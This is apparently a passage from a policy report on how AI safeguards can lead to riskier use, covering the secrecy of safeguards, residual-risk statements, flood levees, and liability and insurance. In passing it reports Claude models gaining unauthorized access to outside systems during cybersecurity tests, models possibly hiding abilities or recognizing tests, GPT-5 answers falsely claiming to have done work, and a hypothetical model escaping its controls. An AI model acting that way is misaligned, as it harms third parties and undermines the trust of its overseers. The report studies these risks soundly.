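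*PrEP Use Among Female Sex Workers* suggests why a known safeguard may cause no offset. The women knew about the drug and mostly thought it lowered the risk of HIV, but many skipped pills and may not have felt protected themselves. Those women would meet Hedlund's condition of noticing the measure but not the condition of feeling safer.

### Hidden car trackers

Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. If someone steals the car, police can switch on the transmitter and follow its signal. According to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), police recovered 95 percent of stolen cars with Lojack, compared with roughly 60 percent overall.

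The economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied how car theft changed as Lojack spread. Their sample covered 57 American cities with more than 250,000 people, from 1981 to 1994, according to *Lojack*, a set of teaching slides on their work. They estimated that every three devices in a central city prevented about one theft a year, and that owners received less than 10 percent of the total benefit. The rest went mostly to other people in the area, because thieves became less likely to steal their cars too.

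Only about 2 percent of cars had the tracker five years after it reached a city, but criminals couldn't tell which ones. If each car that an illegal workshop takes apart has a 2 percent chance of containing a tracker, a workshop that handles 100 cars a year has an 87 percent chance of receiving at least one car that year that could lead the police to it.

In Mexico, Ford installed the same device in certain models in four states and advertised which models had it. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) estimated that theft risk for the protected cars fell by 48 percent, or about 119 thefts a year. But thefts of the same models in states without the program rose by about 22 a year, equal to 18 percent of the reduction.

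Publicity therefore moved some of the harm to other people, though total theft still fell. The size of this shift is uncertain. In *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), an earlier draft of the same research, Gonzalez-Navarro concluded that thefts in neighboring states replaced most of the thefts prevented.

Lojack, a tracking device hidden in cars, could deter American thieves only if they knew it existed, but it was useful to keep secret which cars had it. This example concerns criminals choosing targets rather than owners becoming careless, so it provides little evidence about behavioral offsetting by users. For AI, it supports announcing that staff review a sample of accounts for misuse without revealing which ones.

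### Why secrecy doesn't restrain the developer

A developer knows about its own safeguards, so keeping them secret can only change how users, customers, attackers and rivals behave. Suppose a filter makes each use of a model ten times safer. The developer then triples access to the model, and customers who hear about the filter use the model 1.5 times as much as they otherwise would. Total risk falls to 45 percent of its old level if the filter is public and 30 percent if it is secret. The developer's own response accounts for most of the offset in both cases, and secrecy makes that response harder for outsiders to detect.

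A developer can get some of the benefit of secrecy inside the company by leaving a safeguard out of the risk estimate it uses to justify a release, even though everyone involved knows the safeguard exists. If the estimate has to pass without the safeguard, the safeguard adds protection instead of justifying expansion. An outside verifier can check this by reading the estimate.

Secrecy could also make rivals less careful. A competitor that sees a powerful model on sale without apparent trouble may conclude that it can safely release something similar, not knowing that a secret safeguard prevented the trouble.

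### What secrecy costs

If a company keeps a safeguard secret, outsiders can't test it, so a fault may last longer. Other developers also can't copy it. If five companies of equal size each cause 100 injuries a year, a safeguard that halves injuries prevents 50 a year when one company uses it and 250 when publication leads the other four to adopt it. Offsetting would have to cancel 80 percent of that larger gain before keeping the safeguard secret prevented as many injuries.

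Disclosure laws also limit what a company can hide. Under California's SB 53, large frontier developers may redact their published safety frameworks to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions. Signatories to the EU's code of practice must describe their safeguards to the AI Office. Neither requires a company to publish details that would help an attacker.

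A safeguard that changes what users see is also hard to hide. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some emotional or sensitive ChatGPT messages to a stricter model than the one the user had chosen. The company had announced earlier that month that it would redirect some sensitive conversations, but the chat didn't show when a switch happened. Subscribers who had picked GPT-4o, an older model, noticed that the answers had changed and objected that OpenAI had overridden their choice without telling them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained that the system switched models one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

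OpenAI's stated aim was to handle sensitive conversations with more care, not to prevent offsetting, so the case doesn't test whether secrecy made users more careful. But it shows how briefly such a secret can last. The users' complaint was also reasonable, because they had chosen a particular model and thought they were using it. Unlike participants in a blinded trial, they hadn't agreed in advance not to know which one they were getting. A short notice beside each redirected answer would have addressed much of the objection without revealing exactly what triggers a switch.

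### What to tell each audience

The evidence doesn't justify hiding a safeguard's existence as a general policy. Secrecy has uncertain benefits for users, hardly any effect on the developer's decisions, and definite drawbacks. A developer should normally publish what the safeguard does and how well it works, and withhold only the operating details that attackers could use.

| Audience | What to provide | What to hold back |
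|---|---|---|
| Users | The safeguard's purpose, measured effect and main gaps, plus a notice when it changes or blocks an answer | Exact triggers |
| Business customers | The same, plus results for their kind of work and the level of human review in the tests | Exact triggers |
| Potential attackers | The fact that the company monitors for misuse and acts on it | Which accounts or tasks it samples, and when |
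| Other developers | The method and test results, in confidence where necessary | Current settings |
| Verifiers and regulators | Full operating details and records | Nothing relevant to their checks |

Attackers can read whatever the company publishes for users, so a verifier should review the public description before it appears. The verifier should also compare advertising with the test results. If a filter cuts successful misuse fourfold in realistic tests, the company shouldn't call the whole model "four times safer", because the filter doesn't address ordinary mistakes. If results range from threefold to sixfold, the company should publish the full range, not only the top of it. The company should describe the remaining risk as carefully as the improvement.

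A developer can measure the effect of announcing a safeguard by introducing it quietly for some customers, announcing it to others, and briefly leaving a third group without it. Suppose these groups have 40, 55 and 100 harmful incidents per 100,000 users, respectively. The quiet safeguard prevents 60 incidents and the announced one prevents 45, so the announcement cancels a quarter of the benefit.

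Such a trial suits a safeguard that targets common, minor harms and leaves ordinary answers unchanged. It would be wrong to withhold protection against a serious harm just to measure offsetting. An outside verifier should know about the trial from the start, customers should agree in general terms to take part in safety experiments, and the developer should publish the results within a few months. If the group told about the safeguard does much worse, the developer can change the announcement or limit new uses before telling everyone else.

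## Telling people what risk remains

If a developer advertises only what a safeguard prevents, people may behave as if no risk remained. Flood engineers have faced this problem for decades. A levee, an embankment that holds back a river or the sea, can make the people behind it feel safe from floods, even though water may one day come over the top or through a weak spot.

### The levee effect

The geographer Gilbert White argued in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945) that flood control encourages people to build in places that can still flood. A levee stops the common floods, more people build behind it, and the rare flood that tops it does more damage than it would have before. Researchers now call this the levee effect. White and his colleagues surveyed 17 American urban areas in 1958 and found that building on floodplains was still spreading after two decades of heavy federal spending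 on flood protection.

Suppose ordinary floods hit a town once every 10 years and cost $5 million each, and a larger flood hits once every 100 years and costs $50 million. Each kind adds $0.5 million to the expected yearly loss. A levee that stops only the ordinary floods should halve the $1 million total, unless people build more behind it.

| Property behind the levee | Loss in the large flood | Expected loss a year | Offset fraction |
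|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | $50 million | $0.5 million | 0 |
| 1.5 times as much | $75 million | $0.75 million | 0.5 |
| Twice as much | $100 million | $1 million | 1 |
| Three times as much | $150 million | $1.5 million | 2 |

The town may be content, since it has twice as many homes and businesses for the same expected loss. But the whole loss now comes in one disaster, and many residents will never have seen a flood.

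*A flood damage allowance framework for coastal protection* (2019) points out that levees and storm surge barriers expose people to the maximum loss once water overtops them or they break. A house on stilts, by contrast, still gives some protection when a flood reaches the floor. An AI safeguard can create the same kind of risk as a levee if it stops everyday mistakes and customers respond by trusting the model with equipment it could wreck.

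### How strong the effect is

In *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* (2023), Ding, Lin and colleagues measured urban growth around levees across the United States. After levee construction, growth sped up by 62 percent on the floodplains and 29 percent in the surrounding counties. The difference fits White's account, but it could also arise because governments build levees where they expect towns to grow. The effect weakened after the 1970s, probably because of new floodplain regulations.

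Even a disaster doesn't always discourage building. The geologist Nicholas Pinter reported in 2005 that developers had built about 28,000 homes around St. Louis on land that was under water in the 1993 Midwestern flood.

Other studies suggest that levees mainly keep people from moving away from rivers. Mård and colleagues (2018) used satellite images of nighttime lights to track where people lived after damaging floods. People tended to settle farther from rivers in countries with little flood protection, but their distance didn't change significantly in countries with a lot of it. Ferdous and colleagues (2020) found that better-protected areas along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh were more densely settled and had higher death rates from flooding than less protected ones.

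Haer and colleagues (2020) simulated the choices of governments and households across the European Union. Extreme floods did considerably more damage where governments provided strong protection, but policies that encouraged people to flood-proof their buildings largely cancelled the increase. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how people behave. Overall, the evidence supports a levee effect that varies a lot with local housing demand and rules on building. Few studies can establish what people would have built without the levee, so the effect's usual size is unknown.

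### What a "100-year flood" means

Many American levees are meant to withstand the "100-year flood". *Impacts of Antarctic fast dynamics on sea-level projections and coastal flood defense* (2016) explains that a 100-year return period corresponds to an average chance of 1 in 100 each year. But the name suggests a flood that comes once a century, so a buyer may think the next one is far off, or that a town flooded last year is safe for another 99 years.

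The chance of getting through one year without a larger flood is 0.99. Over a 30-year mortgage, it is

0.99^30 = 0.74,

which leaves a 26 percent chance of at least one flood that exceeds the levee's design. For a 500-year levee, the figure is about 6 percent. *Deep Uncertainty Surrounding Coastal Flood Risk Projections* (2017) describes Louisiana's targets as 100-year protection for general projects and 500-year protection for critical buildings such as hospitals.

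Even 26 percent can be too low, because a levee may break before water reaches the top. If such breaks add 0.5 percentage points to the yearly risk, the 30-year chance of flooding rises to 36 percent. The yearly risk can also grow as land sinks, seas rise and storms strengthen. If it climbs steadily from 1 to 3 percent over the 30 years, the chance of flooding in that time is about 45 percent.

AI failure rates are just as easy to misread. At a failure rate of one in a million uses, a company that uses the model 100,000 times a year has a 39 percent chance of at least one failure in five years, even though the rate sounds negligible.

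### Which wording changes decisions

People take a risk more seriously when its probability is stated over a longer period. Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006) found that people who read a flood probability for 30 years perceived more danger than people who read one for a single year. In six experiments with real money at stake, Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020) found that giving the cumulative probability made people more willing to buy insurance. The effect persisted when participants decided repeatedly and saw the results, which is encouraging because people who go several rounds without a loss might otherwise conclude that insurance is a waste.

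Information about a particular house can also change what people buy. The property website Redfin randomly chose which of 17.5 million users saw flood-risk information for the homes they viewed. Fairweather and colleagues (2024) report that the information affected searches, offers and final purchases, and that buyers gave up other features to get a safer home. This is stronger evidence than a survey because the buyers were spending their own money.

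The evidence on building in floodplains is less direct. Hino and Burke (2021) estimated that American homes in floodplains sold for about 2 percent less than similar homes elsewhere, although the expected flood losses justified a discount of roughly 5 to 11 percent. The discount was larger in states with stricter disclosure laws. Better disclosure should therefore make building there less profitable, but a builder can still sell such homes for more than their risk warrants.

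### American rules for land behind levees

US flood maps use the 100-year flood to define high-risk zones. Since 1973, federal law has generally required flood insurance on mortgaged buildings in these zones if the lender is federally regulated or the loan is federally backed. If an engineer certifies that a levee will hold back the 100-year flood, usually with at least three feet to spare, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) accredits the levee and can map the land behind it as moderate-risk. Owners there no longer have to buy insurance under federal law, and new buildings don't have to meet the federal standards for high-risk zones.

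This gives a town a strong reason to reach the 100-year standard and much less reason to exceed it. It can also mislead residents. Ludy and Kondolf (2012) surveyed residents of a new subdivision in Stockton, California, that was below sea level but officially outside the floodplain because of a levee. Respondents generally didn't understand their flood risk, though about 70 percent had a university degree.

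Insurance figures suggest how much a flood map's boundaries affect whether homeowners buy flood insurance. Dixon and colleagues at RAND estimated in 2006 that about half of single-family homes in high-risk zones had it, compared with about 1 percent outside them. Part of that gap reflects the difference in risk.

FEMA prints warnings on its maps that levees can fail, and it recommends that people living behind them buy flood insurance. Congress considered making this insurance compulsory but left the requirement out of its 2012 flood insurance reform. Since 2010, California has sent yearly flood risk notices to owners of property behind many Central Valley levees. Since 2021, FEMA has also set premiums according to each building's own risk, including the protection from nearby levees. A premium can therefore reflect the remaining risk both inside and outside the mapped high-risk flood zone,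 but only people who ask for a quote will see it.

An AI certificate with a single pass mark could create the same problem. If a hospital must keep human reviewers for an uncertified model but is allowed to drop them for a certified one, it might treat a model that barely passes as if it made no mistakes. It would be better if the certificate included the model's remaining failure rate and the rules relaxed gradually as that rate fell.

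### How disclosure can backfire

Admitting a problem can make the person who admits it behave worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of a jar of coins seen only from a distance. Each volunteer received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely. Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested $16.48 on average. Advisers who earned more when the volunteer guessed high suggested $20.16 if they didn't disclose this conflict of interest and $24.16 if they did.

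Volunteers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, so their estimates were worse than without the disclosure. The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected a discount, or because they felt that fair warning entitled them to. A developer that publishes a warning could similarly reason that customers know the model makes mistakes and are responsible for checking its output. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI companies.

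Disclosure can also pressure the person who receives it. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after learning of a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from a third party or when people could change their minds in private.

Whether disclosure helps or harms also depends on what the adviser can still change. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers decide whether to accept a conflict of interest. More of them avoided the conflict when they knew they would have to disclose it. A developer should therefore commit to publishing its risk statement before it settles the terms of a release, while it can still reduce the risk.

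### Anthropic's risk ratings

Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing in AI to a regular public statement of residual risk. For each type of threat, Anthropic's policy requires it to analyze the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The company also promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses "significant risks in absolute terms", even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' systems. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because it adds little to that risk, it must also describe what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation.

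This promise closes an important gap, because people can't learn how much danger they are in from the claim that "others are just as dangerous". However, Anthropic decides what counts as significant, and it rates the risk in words, without numbers. The table tracks its rating of the risk that its models will, on their own, take harmful actions that contribute to a catastrophe. The wording comes from Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) and the reports that followed, which defined the risk in slightly different ways.

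| Assessment | Main model | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Low |

The main reason for the change in August was uncertainty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models attributes the higher rating to recent disclosures about how its models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Claude had been told in the evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. Anthropic disclosed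 three of the cases in July and the fourth in September.

In the August report, Anthropic argued that its individual claims supported a rating of "very low", then chose "low" because it had become less sure of them. Raising the rating was right, because a company that has just learned its models did something unexpected should trust its own reassurances less. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its February rating of "very low" for another risk, the one from automated research.

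Anthropic also acknowledges in the report that the assessment could be wrong, because its models might hide their abilities better or recognize tests more often than it believes, or might change suddenly as they get larger. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees with the "low" rating but not with all the reasoning behind it. Anthropic examined eight specific ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and he objects that ruling those out doesn't rule out others that nobody listed. He also notes that the rating covers only present models.

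When a risk rating rises from "very low" to "low" without numbers, readers can't tell whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. They also can't easily tell what kind of harm the rating covers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) presented the raised rating as covering "smaller hazards", although Anthropic's policy describes the threat as sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely.

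Climate scientists have had similar trouble. The UN's climate panel defines "very likely" as a probability above 90 percent and "very unlikely" as one below 10 percent. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) found that readers took such terms to mean probabilities much closer to 50 percent, even when they could look up the definitions. Printing the numerical range beside the word reduced the misunderstanding. Anthropic could likewise print a range beside "low", such as a yearly chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, if that is what it means. The estimate would be rough, but readers could compare it with the next one.

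A carefully worded claim can still suggest more than its author intended. Readers took a sentence in Anthropic's April report to mean that the company saw a way to fix alignment failures in future models. Anthropic had meant only the failures it had already found in Mythos Preview, and it corrected the text. A developer could catch such misunderstandings earlier by asking a few outsiders to explain a draft in their own words.

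### OpenAI's GPT-5 system card

A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran on a model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, gave more numbers than Anthropic's ratings do, but on a narrower question. In conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, OpenAI's detector flagged 2.1 percent of answers from GPT-5's reasoning model as deceptive, compared with 4.8 percent for its predecessor, o3. Deception included claiming to have done work that the model hadn't done. OpenAI also reported that about 81 percent of the detector's flags were correct and that the detector caught about 84 percent of the real cases.

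This figure is far more useful to a customer than "low", because a business that receives 10,000 such answers a month can use it to estimate that roughly 200 will be deceptive. But the improvement is per answer, so if people asked the new model for more than about 2.3 times as many answers, they would receive more deceptive ones in total than before.

OpenAI was less specific about severe harm. As a precaution, it treated the model as highly capable in biology, and it judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. The public can't tell from this how much risk OpenAI considered acceptable. Anthropic's reports are better on this point because they at least rate the remaining risk, so readers can see if it gets worse.

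### A template for a residual-risk statement

A useful statement should let readers work out what the risk means for them, given how much they use the system. The table fills in a template for a hypothetical AI agent that pays a company's invoices. The agent makes 2,000 payments a month, and a second program checks each one against the invoice.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| What the safeguard doesn't cover | The checker doesn't detect forged invoices. |
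| The rate of failure | About 4 in 10,000 payments are wrong after checking, or about 10 a year at your current use. There is also a 1 percent chance each year of a fault that misdirects a full day's payments, or about 5 percent over five years. |
| What greater use would do | At 10,000 payments a month, expect about 48 wrong payments a year, and five times the loss from a one-day fault. These figures assume that staff review every payment above $5,000. |
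| How uncertain the figures are | We found 20 errors in 50,000 test payments, so the true rate is probably between 2.4 and 6.2 in 10,000 for invoices like those we tested. The estimate for the one-day fault is a judgment and could be ten times too low. |
| What would change the assessment | We will revise these figures if the error rate passes 6 in 10,000 in any quarter, if the agent gains a new tool, or after 12 months. |

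The row on greater use matters most for behavioral offsetting, and it is the one developers are most likely to leave out. It shows the customer that the reassuring figures depend on how she uses the agent now. She should see it again when she tries to raise the payment limit or remove a reviewer, because by then she may have forgotten what she read when she bought the agent.

Repeating the warning also makes sense because people forget a risk that hasn't hurt them lately. The economist Justin Gallagher found in 2014 that the number of American flood insurance policies rose by about 9 percent after a flood and then fell back to its old level within nine years.

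### When the reader gains from the risk

An honest statement of the remaining risk corrects a mistaken belief, but it doesn't change what the reader wants. In the earlier example from Trammell's model, giving the correct figure to a developer that overestimates its safety work raises the chance of survival from 17 to 47 percent. If the developer didn't expand at all, the chance would be 78 percent. The correction therefore prevents about half of the loss from expanding, and the developer knowingly accepts the rest.

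Investors are in a similar position. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) adds that the company said its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Investors still bought about $81 billion of shares in November. They may have doubted the warning, or believed it and bought anyway because they would receive the profits but share the danger with everyone else. Companies also list every serious risk in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so investors may have learned little from the warning about how likely the harm was.

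Anthropic's own response to its August rating was limited too. It had no plans to release Model 2, but Axios reported that the company wasn't slowing development broadly. That may be consistent with the rating, since a risk can rise and still be acceptable. But a developer isn't obliged to act on a worse rating unless it has said in advance which rating would make it stop.

The same conflict can arise for a business customer. Suppose a company would save $300,000 a year by dropping the staff who review an AI agent's work, and the extra mistakes would cost the company $50,000 and its clients $400,000. Even an accurate statement of the remaining risk would give the company no financial reason to keep the reviewers, because dropping them would still save it $250,000 overall. The clients might object or take their business elsewhere, but only if they see the figures. The developer should therefore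 publish the statement and require business customers to pass on the parts that affect their clients, instead of leaving it in a contract that only the company reads.

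## Liability and insurance that leave developers exposed to residual risk

The company that could save money by dropping the staff who review its AI agent's work would benefit only because its clients would bear most of the harm. If it had to pay for their $400,000 of losses, dropping the reviewers would leave it $150,000 a year worse off, so it would have a reason to keep them. Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm, works the same way on a developer that responds to a safeguard by expanding, because growth that raises expected harm also raises the developer's expected costs.

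### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a company pays for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays even if it took reasonable care.

The difference matters when a developer expands. Suppose a developer earns $12 million from its first million uses a year, $9 million from the second, $6 million from the third, $3 million from the fourth and nothing after that. Every million uses cause $10 million of harm to other people without a safeguard and $4 million with it. The safeguard is cheap and the developer's rivals already use it, so a court would consider it careless to sell the model without the safeguard.

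| Situation | Uses a year | Harm a year | Who bears the harm | Offset fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard, either rule | 1 million | $10 million | Developer | |
| Safeguard, same use | 1 million | $4 million | Depends on the rule | 0 |
| Safeguard, strict liability | 3 million | $12 million | Developer | 1.3 |
| Safeguard, negligence | 4 million | $16 million | Victims | 2 |

Under negligence, a developer that adopts the safeguard doesn't pay for the remaining harm, so it expands until it runs out of customers. It sells even the fourth million uses, which earn $3 million but cause $4 million of harm, because others bear the loss. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for that harm, so it wouldn't sell them. It would still sell the second and third million, which earn more than the harm they cause, so total harm would rise. Strict liability deters only expansion that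 causes more harm than it earns, so keeping total harm from rising requires a ceiling.

Economists distinguish between care and activity. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of driving, where care is how cautiously someone drives each mile and activity is how many miles she drives. Negligence cases are mostly about care, and courts seldom ask whether a careful company should have done less business.

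In theory, reasonable care includes every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, which resembles ALARP without the gross disproportion test. In practice, Trout notes, courts mostly compare a company with its industry's best practices. But following common practice isn't a complete defense, so a developer could be liable even if it is as careful as its rivals. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner was liable for having no working radio receiver, even though many tugboats lacked one.

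American courts apply strict liability to some abnormally dangerous activities, and an essay in Noema argues that they should treat frontier AI like blasting or keeping wild animals. A developer would then pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit, so it might withhold some worthwhile uses. Strict liability is still the better rule for limiting offsetting, especially where victims never chose to use the system.

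### When the harm is larger than the company

Neither rule works well if the developer can't pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets, and its model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $200 billion in harm. A safeguard costing $0.5 billion a year would halve that chance, reducing the expected annual harm from $2 billion to $1 billion, so society would gain more than the safeguard costs. But the developer can lose only its $20 billion in assets, so the safeguard reduces its own expected annual loss from $0.2 billion to $0.1 billion. The developer doesn't buy the safeguard because it costs more than that reduction.

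Compulsory insurance can reverse this decision if the premium depends on the risk. The table assumes that insurers charge exactly the expected loss they take on.

| Arrangement | Developer's yearly cost of the risk without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Saving | Buys the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $0.2 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | No |
| Full cover, premium based on risk | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Yes |
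| Full cover, flat premium | $2 billion | $2 billion | 0 | No |
| $20 billion of cover, premium based on risk | $0.4 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion | No |

A flat premium gives the developer even less reason to be careful than having no insurance, because the developer no longer risks its own assets. The last row is closer to what the market could provide. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover, and the developer's own assets would pay for another $20 billion of harm. The combined $40 billion is too little to make the safeguard worth buying.

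The same gap encourages the developer to expand deployment. With the safeguard in place and no insurance, doubling deployment would add $1 billion to expected harm but only $0.1 billion to the developer's expected losses.

Trout thinks Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay a $20 billion judgment, and Anthropic probably could too since its $81 billion share offering. For companies that size, overconfidence may be a bigger problem than inability to pay. If the developer in the example believes the chance of disaster is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, liability alone makes the safeguard seem worth only $10 million. An insurance premium reflects the insurer's estimate of the risk, so the developer has to pay for that risk even if it believes the risk is lower.

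### How insurance can cause offsetting

Insurance protects a company from financial loss, so the company may take more risk, which economists call moral hazard. If a developer with full cover doubles deployment in the middle of the year, the insurer covers the extra expected losses and the developer pays nothing more until the policy is renewed. Insurers can limit this extra risk-taking in several ways.

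| Remedy | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deductible | The developer pays the first $1 billion of any loss | Raising the chance of disaster by half a percentage point costs it only $5 million a year |
| Shared losses | The developer pays 10 percent of every loss | Its share of a $200 billion loss would use up all its assets |
| Exclusion | The insurer won't pay if the developer removed human review | Victims may get nothing |
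| Inspection | The insurer's engineers check the monitoring and the model's permissions | It is expensive, and inspectors may miss internal use |
| Premium that rises with exposure | The developer pays a set amount per use | The developer may underreport use |

A premium that rises with exposure does the most to limit offsetting. In the example with four million uses, a premium of $4 per use would make the developer stop at three million, as strict liability does. Charging by use requires an outside audit of the usage logs. The rate should also rise when customers give the model more dangerous tools or stop checking its work.

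Exclusions for breaking a policy's terms work better if the insurer has to pay victims regardless and then recover the money from the developer. The developer then loses its protection, but victims still receive compensation.

### Whether insurers reduce risk in practice

The most convincing evidence on pricing comes from underground fuel tanks. In the late 1980s, the US government began requiring gas stations to show that they could pay to clean up leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that covered cleanup at a price that didn't depend on a station's risk. By the mid-1990s, the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its gasoline tax to rescue its fund, while Michigan closed its own and left owners to buy private insurance.

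*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) found that after Michigan switched from a state fund to private insurance, the share of its tanks that leaked fell by more than 20 percent relative to neighboring states that kept their funds. The switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs. Private insurers charged less for safer equipment, so owners closed or replaced tanks that were likely to leak. The comparison has unusually little selection bias because nearly all owners used a state fund where one existed.

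Requiring insurance can also reduce the amount of risky activity. In 2001, Texas began requiring oil and gas drillers to insure against damage beyond what their own assets could cover. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers then broke water protection rules less often, while large drillers' behavior hardly changed. Many small drillers cut production, and the worst left the market. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that most of this production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production, which may have done more harm than good, stopped.

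Other insurers have done less well. Trout cites strong evidence that car insurance causes moral hazard, and a study that found employment insurers coached companies more on avoiding lawsuits than on treating workers better. Some cyber insurers hired lawyers who helped companies hide damaging information. But Tech Policy Press credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication an industry standard.

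Trout concludes that insurers do the most good when they cover large, rare accidents for a few big customers, because a single claim could then ruin the insurer. He works for an AI insurer and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the tank and drilling studies support part of his case. An insurer can judge much of a tank's risk from its age and material, but nobody has an equally good measure for a frontier model, so a premium for AI would be less accurate.

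### Nuclear power's layers of cover

Nuclear power had the same problem of rare accidents too expensive for any one company. In its early days, no insurer would cover a power plant. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with this by combining compulsory cover with a cap on liability. It now has two main layers:

1. Each plant's owner buys private insurance, which since 2024 has had to cover $500 million per site.
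2. If an accident costs more, the owners of all American power reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly installments of at most about $25 million.

With about 95 reactors, the shared pool could raise roughly $15 billion, for a total of about $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total, although Congress has promised to consider further compensation. The pool has never had to pay. Three Mile Island, the worst American accident, cost insurers about $71 million.

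Europe's arrangements are smaller. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the Paris Convention requires at least €700 million of private cover, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together.

The American pool gives each reactor owner a reason to care about the others' safety, since one owner's accident could cost another hundreds of millions of dollars. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up an institute that sends engineers from one plant to inspect another. But a reactor's contribution to the pool doesn't depend on how safe it is. The first layer of insurance partly compensates for this, because its provider, American Nuclear Insurers, has engineers inspect plants and bases premiums partly on what they find.

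Critics call the U.S. cap on nuclear liability a subsidy because it spares reactor owners the cost of insuring against larger disasters. Kierans and colleagues note that a cap limits what victims can claim but not the harm an accident can do. Compensation for Fukushima has come to more than $70 billion, several times the U.S. limit. The subsidy is hard to estimate because it depends on the probability of accidents that have hardly ever happened. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 per reactor each year, while economists' earlier estimates ran into the millions.

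A liability cap would be worth most to the richest AI developers. With a 1 percent yearly chance of $200 billion in harm and liability capped at $16 billion, a developer with $20 billion in assets would save about $40 million a year in expected losses, because it could have paid only $4 billion more without the cap. A developer that could have paid the full $200 billion would save $1.84 billion a year and lose most of its financial reason for caution.

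### Proposals for AI

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to charge developers for disasters too large for anyone to pay for. A court would add punitive damages to a victim's compensation after a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains that the aim is to make the amount developers expect to pay roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause.

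For example, suppose a model has a 5 percent chance each year of escaping its controls and causing $100 million in damage before its developer stops it. It also has a 0.01 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, which the developer could never pay. The expected harm from the larger disaster is $100 million a year. To charge for it through the smaller accident, a court would add

$100 million ÷ 0.05 = $2 billion

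to the $100 million in compensation. The developer would then have a reason to prevent the catastrophe, even though no court could make it pay for one.

The calculation requires a court to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. If the estimate could be ten times too high or too low, the right award could be anywhere from $200 million to $20 billion. A developer might also prevent small accidents without reducing the chance of a disaster. Damages should therefore be highest when the same measures would have prevented both the accident and the disaster.

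American courts would probably resist such awards. They usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that these damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. In the example they are 20 times. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages, which the Supreme Court reduced to about $500 million in 2008. Weil's proposal would probably need legislation.

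The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a proposal that includes strict liability and insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. Trout proposes a narrower insurance rule that would require only the leading developers to buy cover for specified catastrophes, with a limit of at least $2 billion. Insurers couldn't exclude biological attacks or failures of critical infrastructure, and a developer couldn't insure itself through its own subsidiary.

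Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse such large policies or charge more than 10 percent of the cover each year, or more than $200 million a year for $2 billion of cover. He therefore wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they didn't, the government would force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly. A mutual could draw on developers' own engineers, and each member would lose money when another had an accident. But the members would be judging themselves, so the regulator should be able to check the mutual's inspections and premiums.

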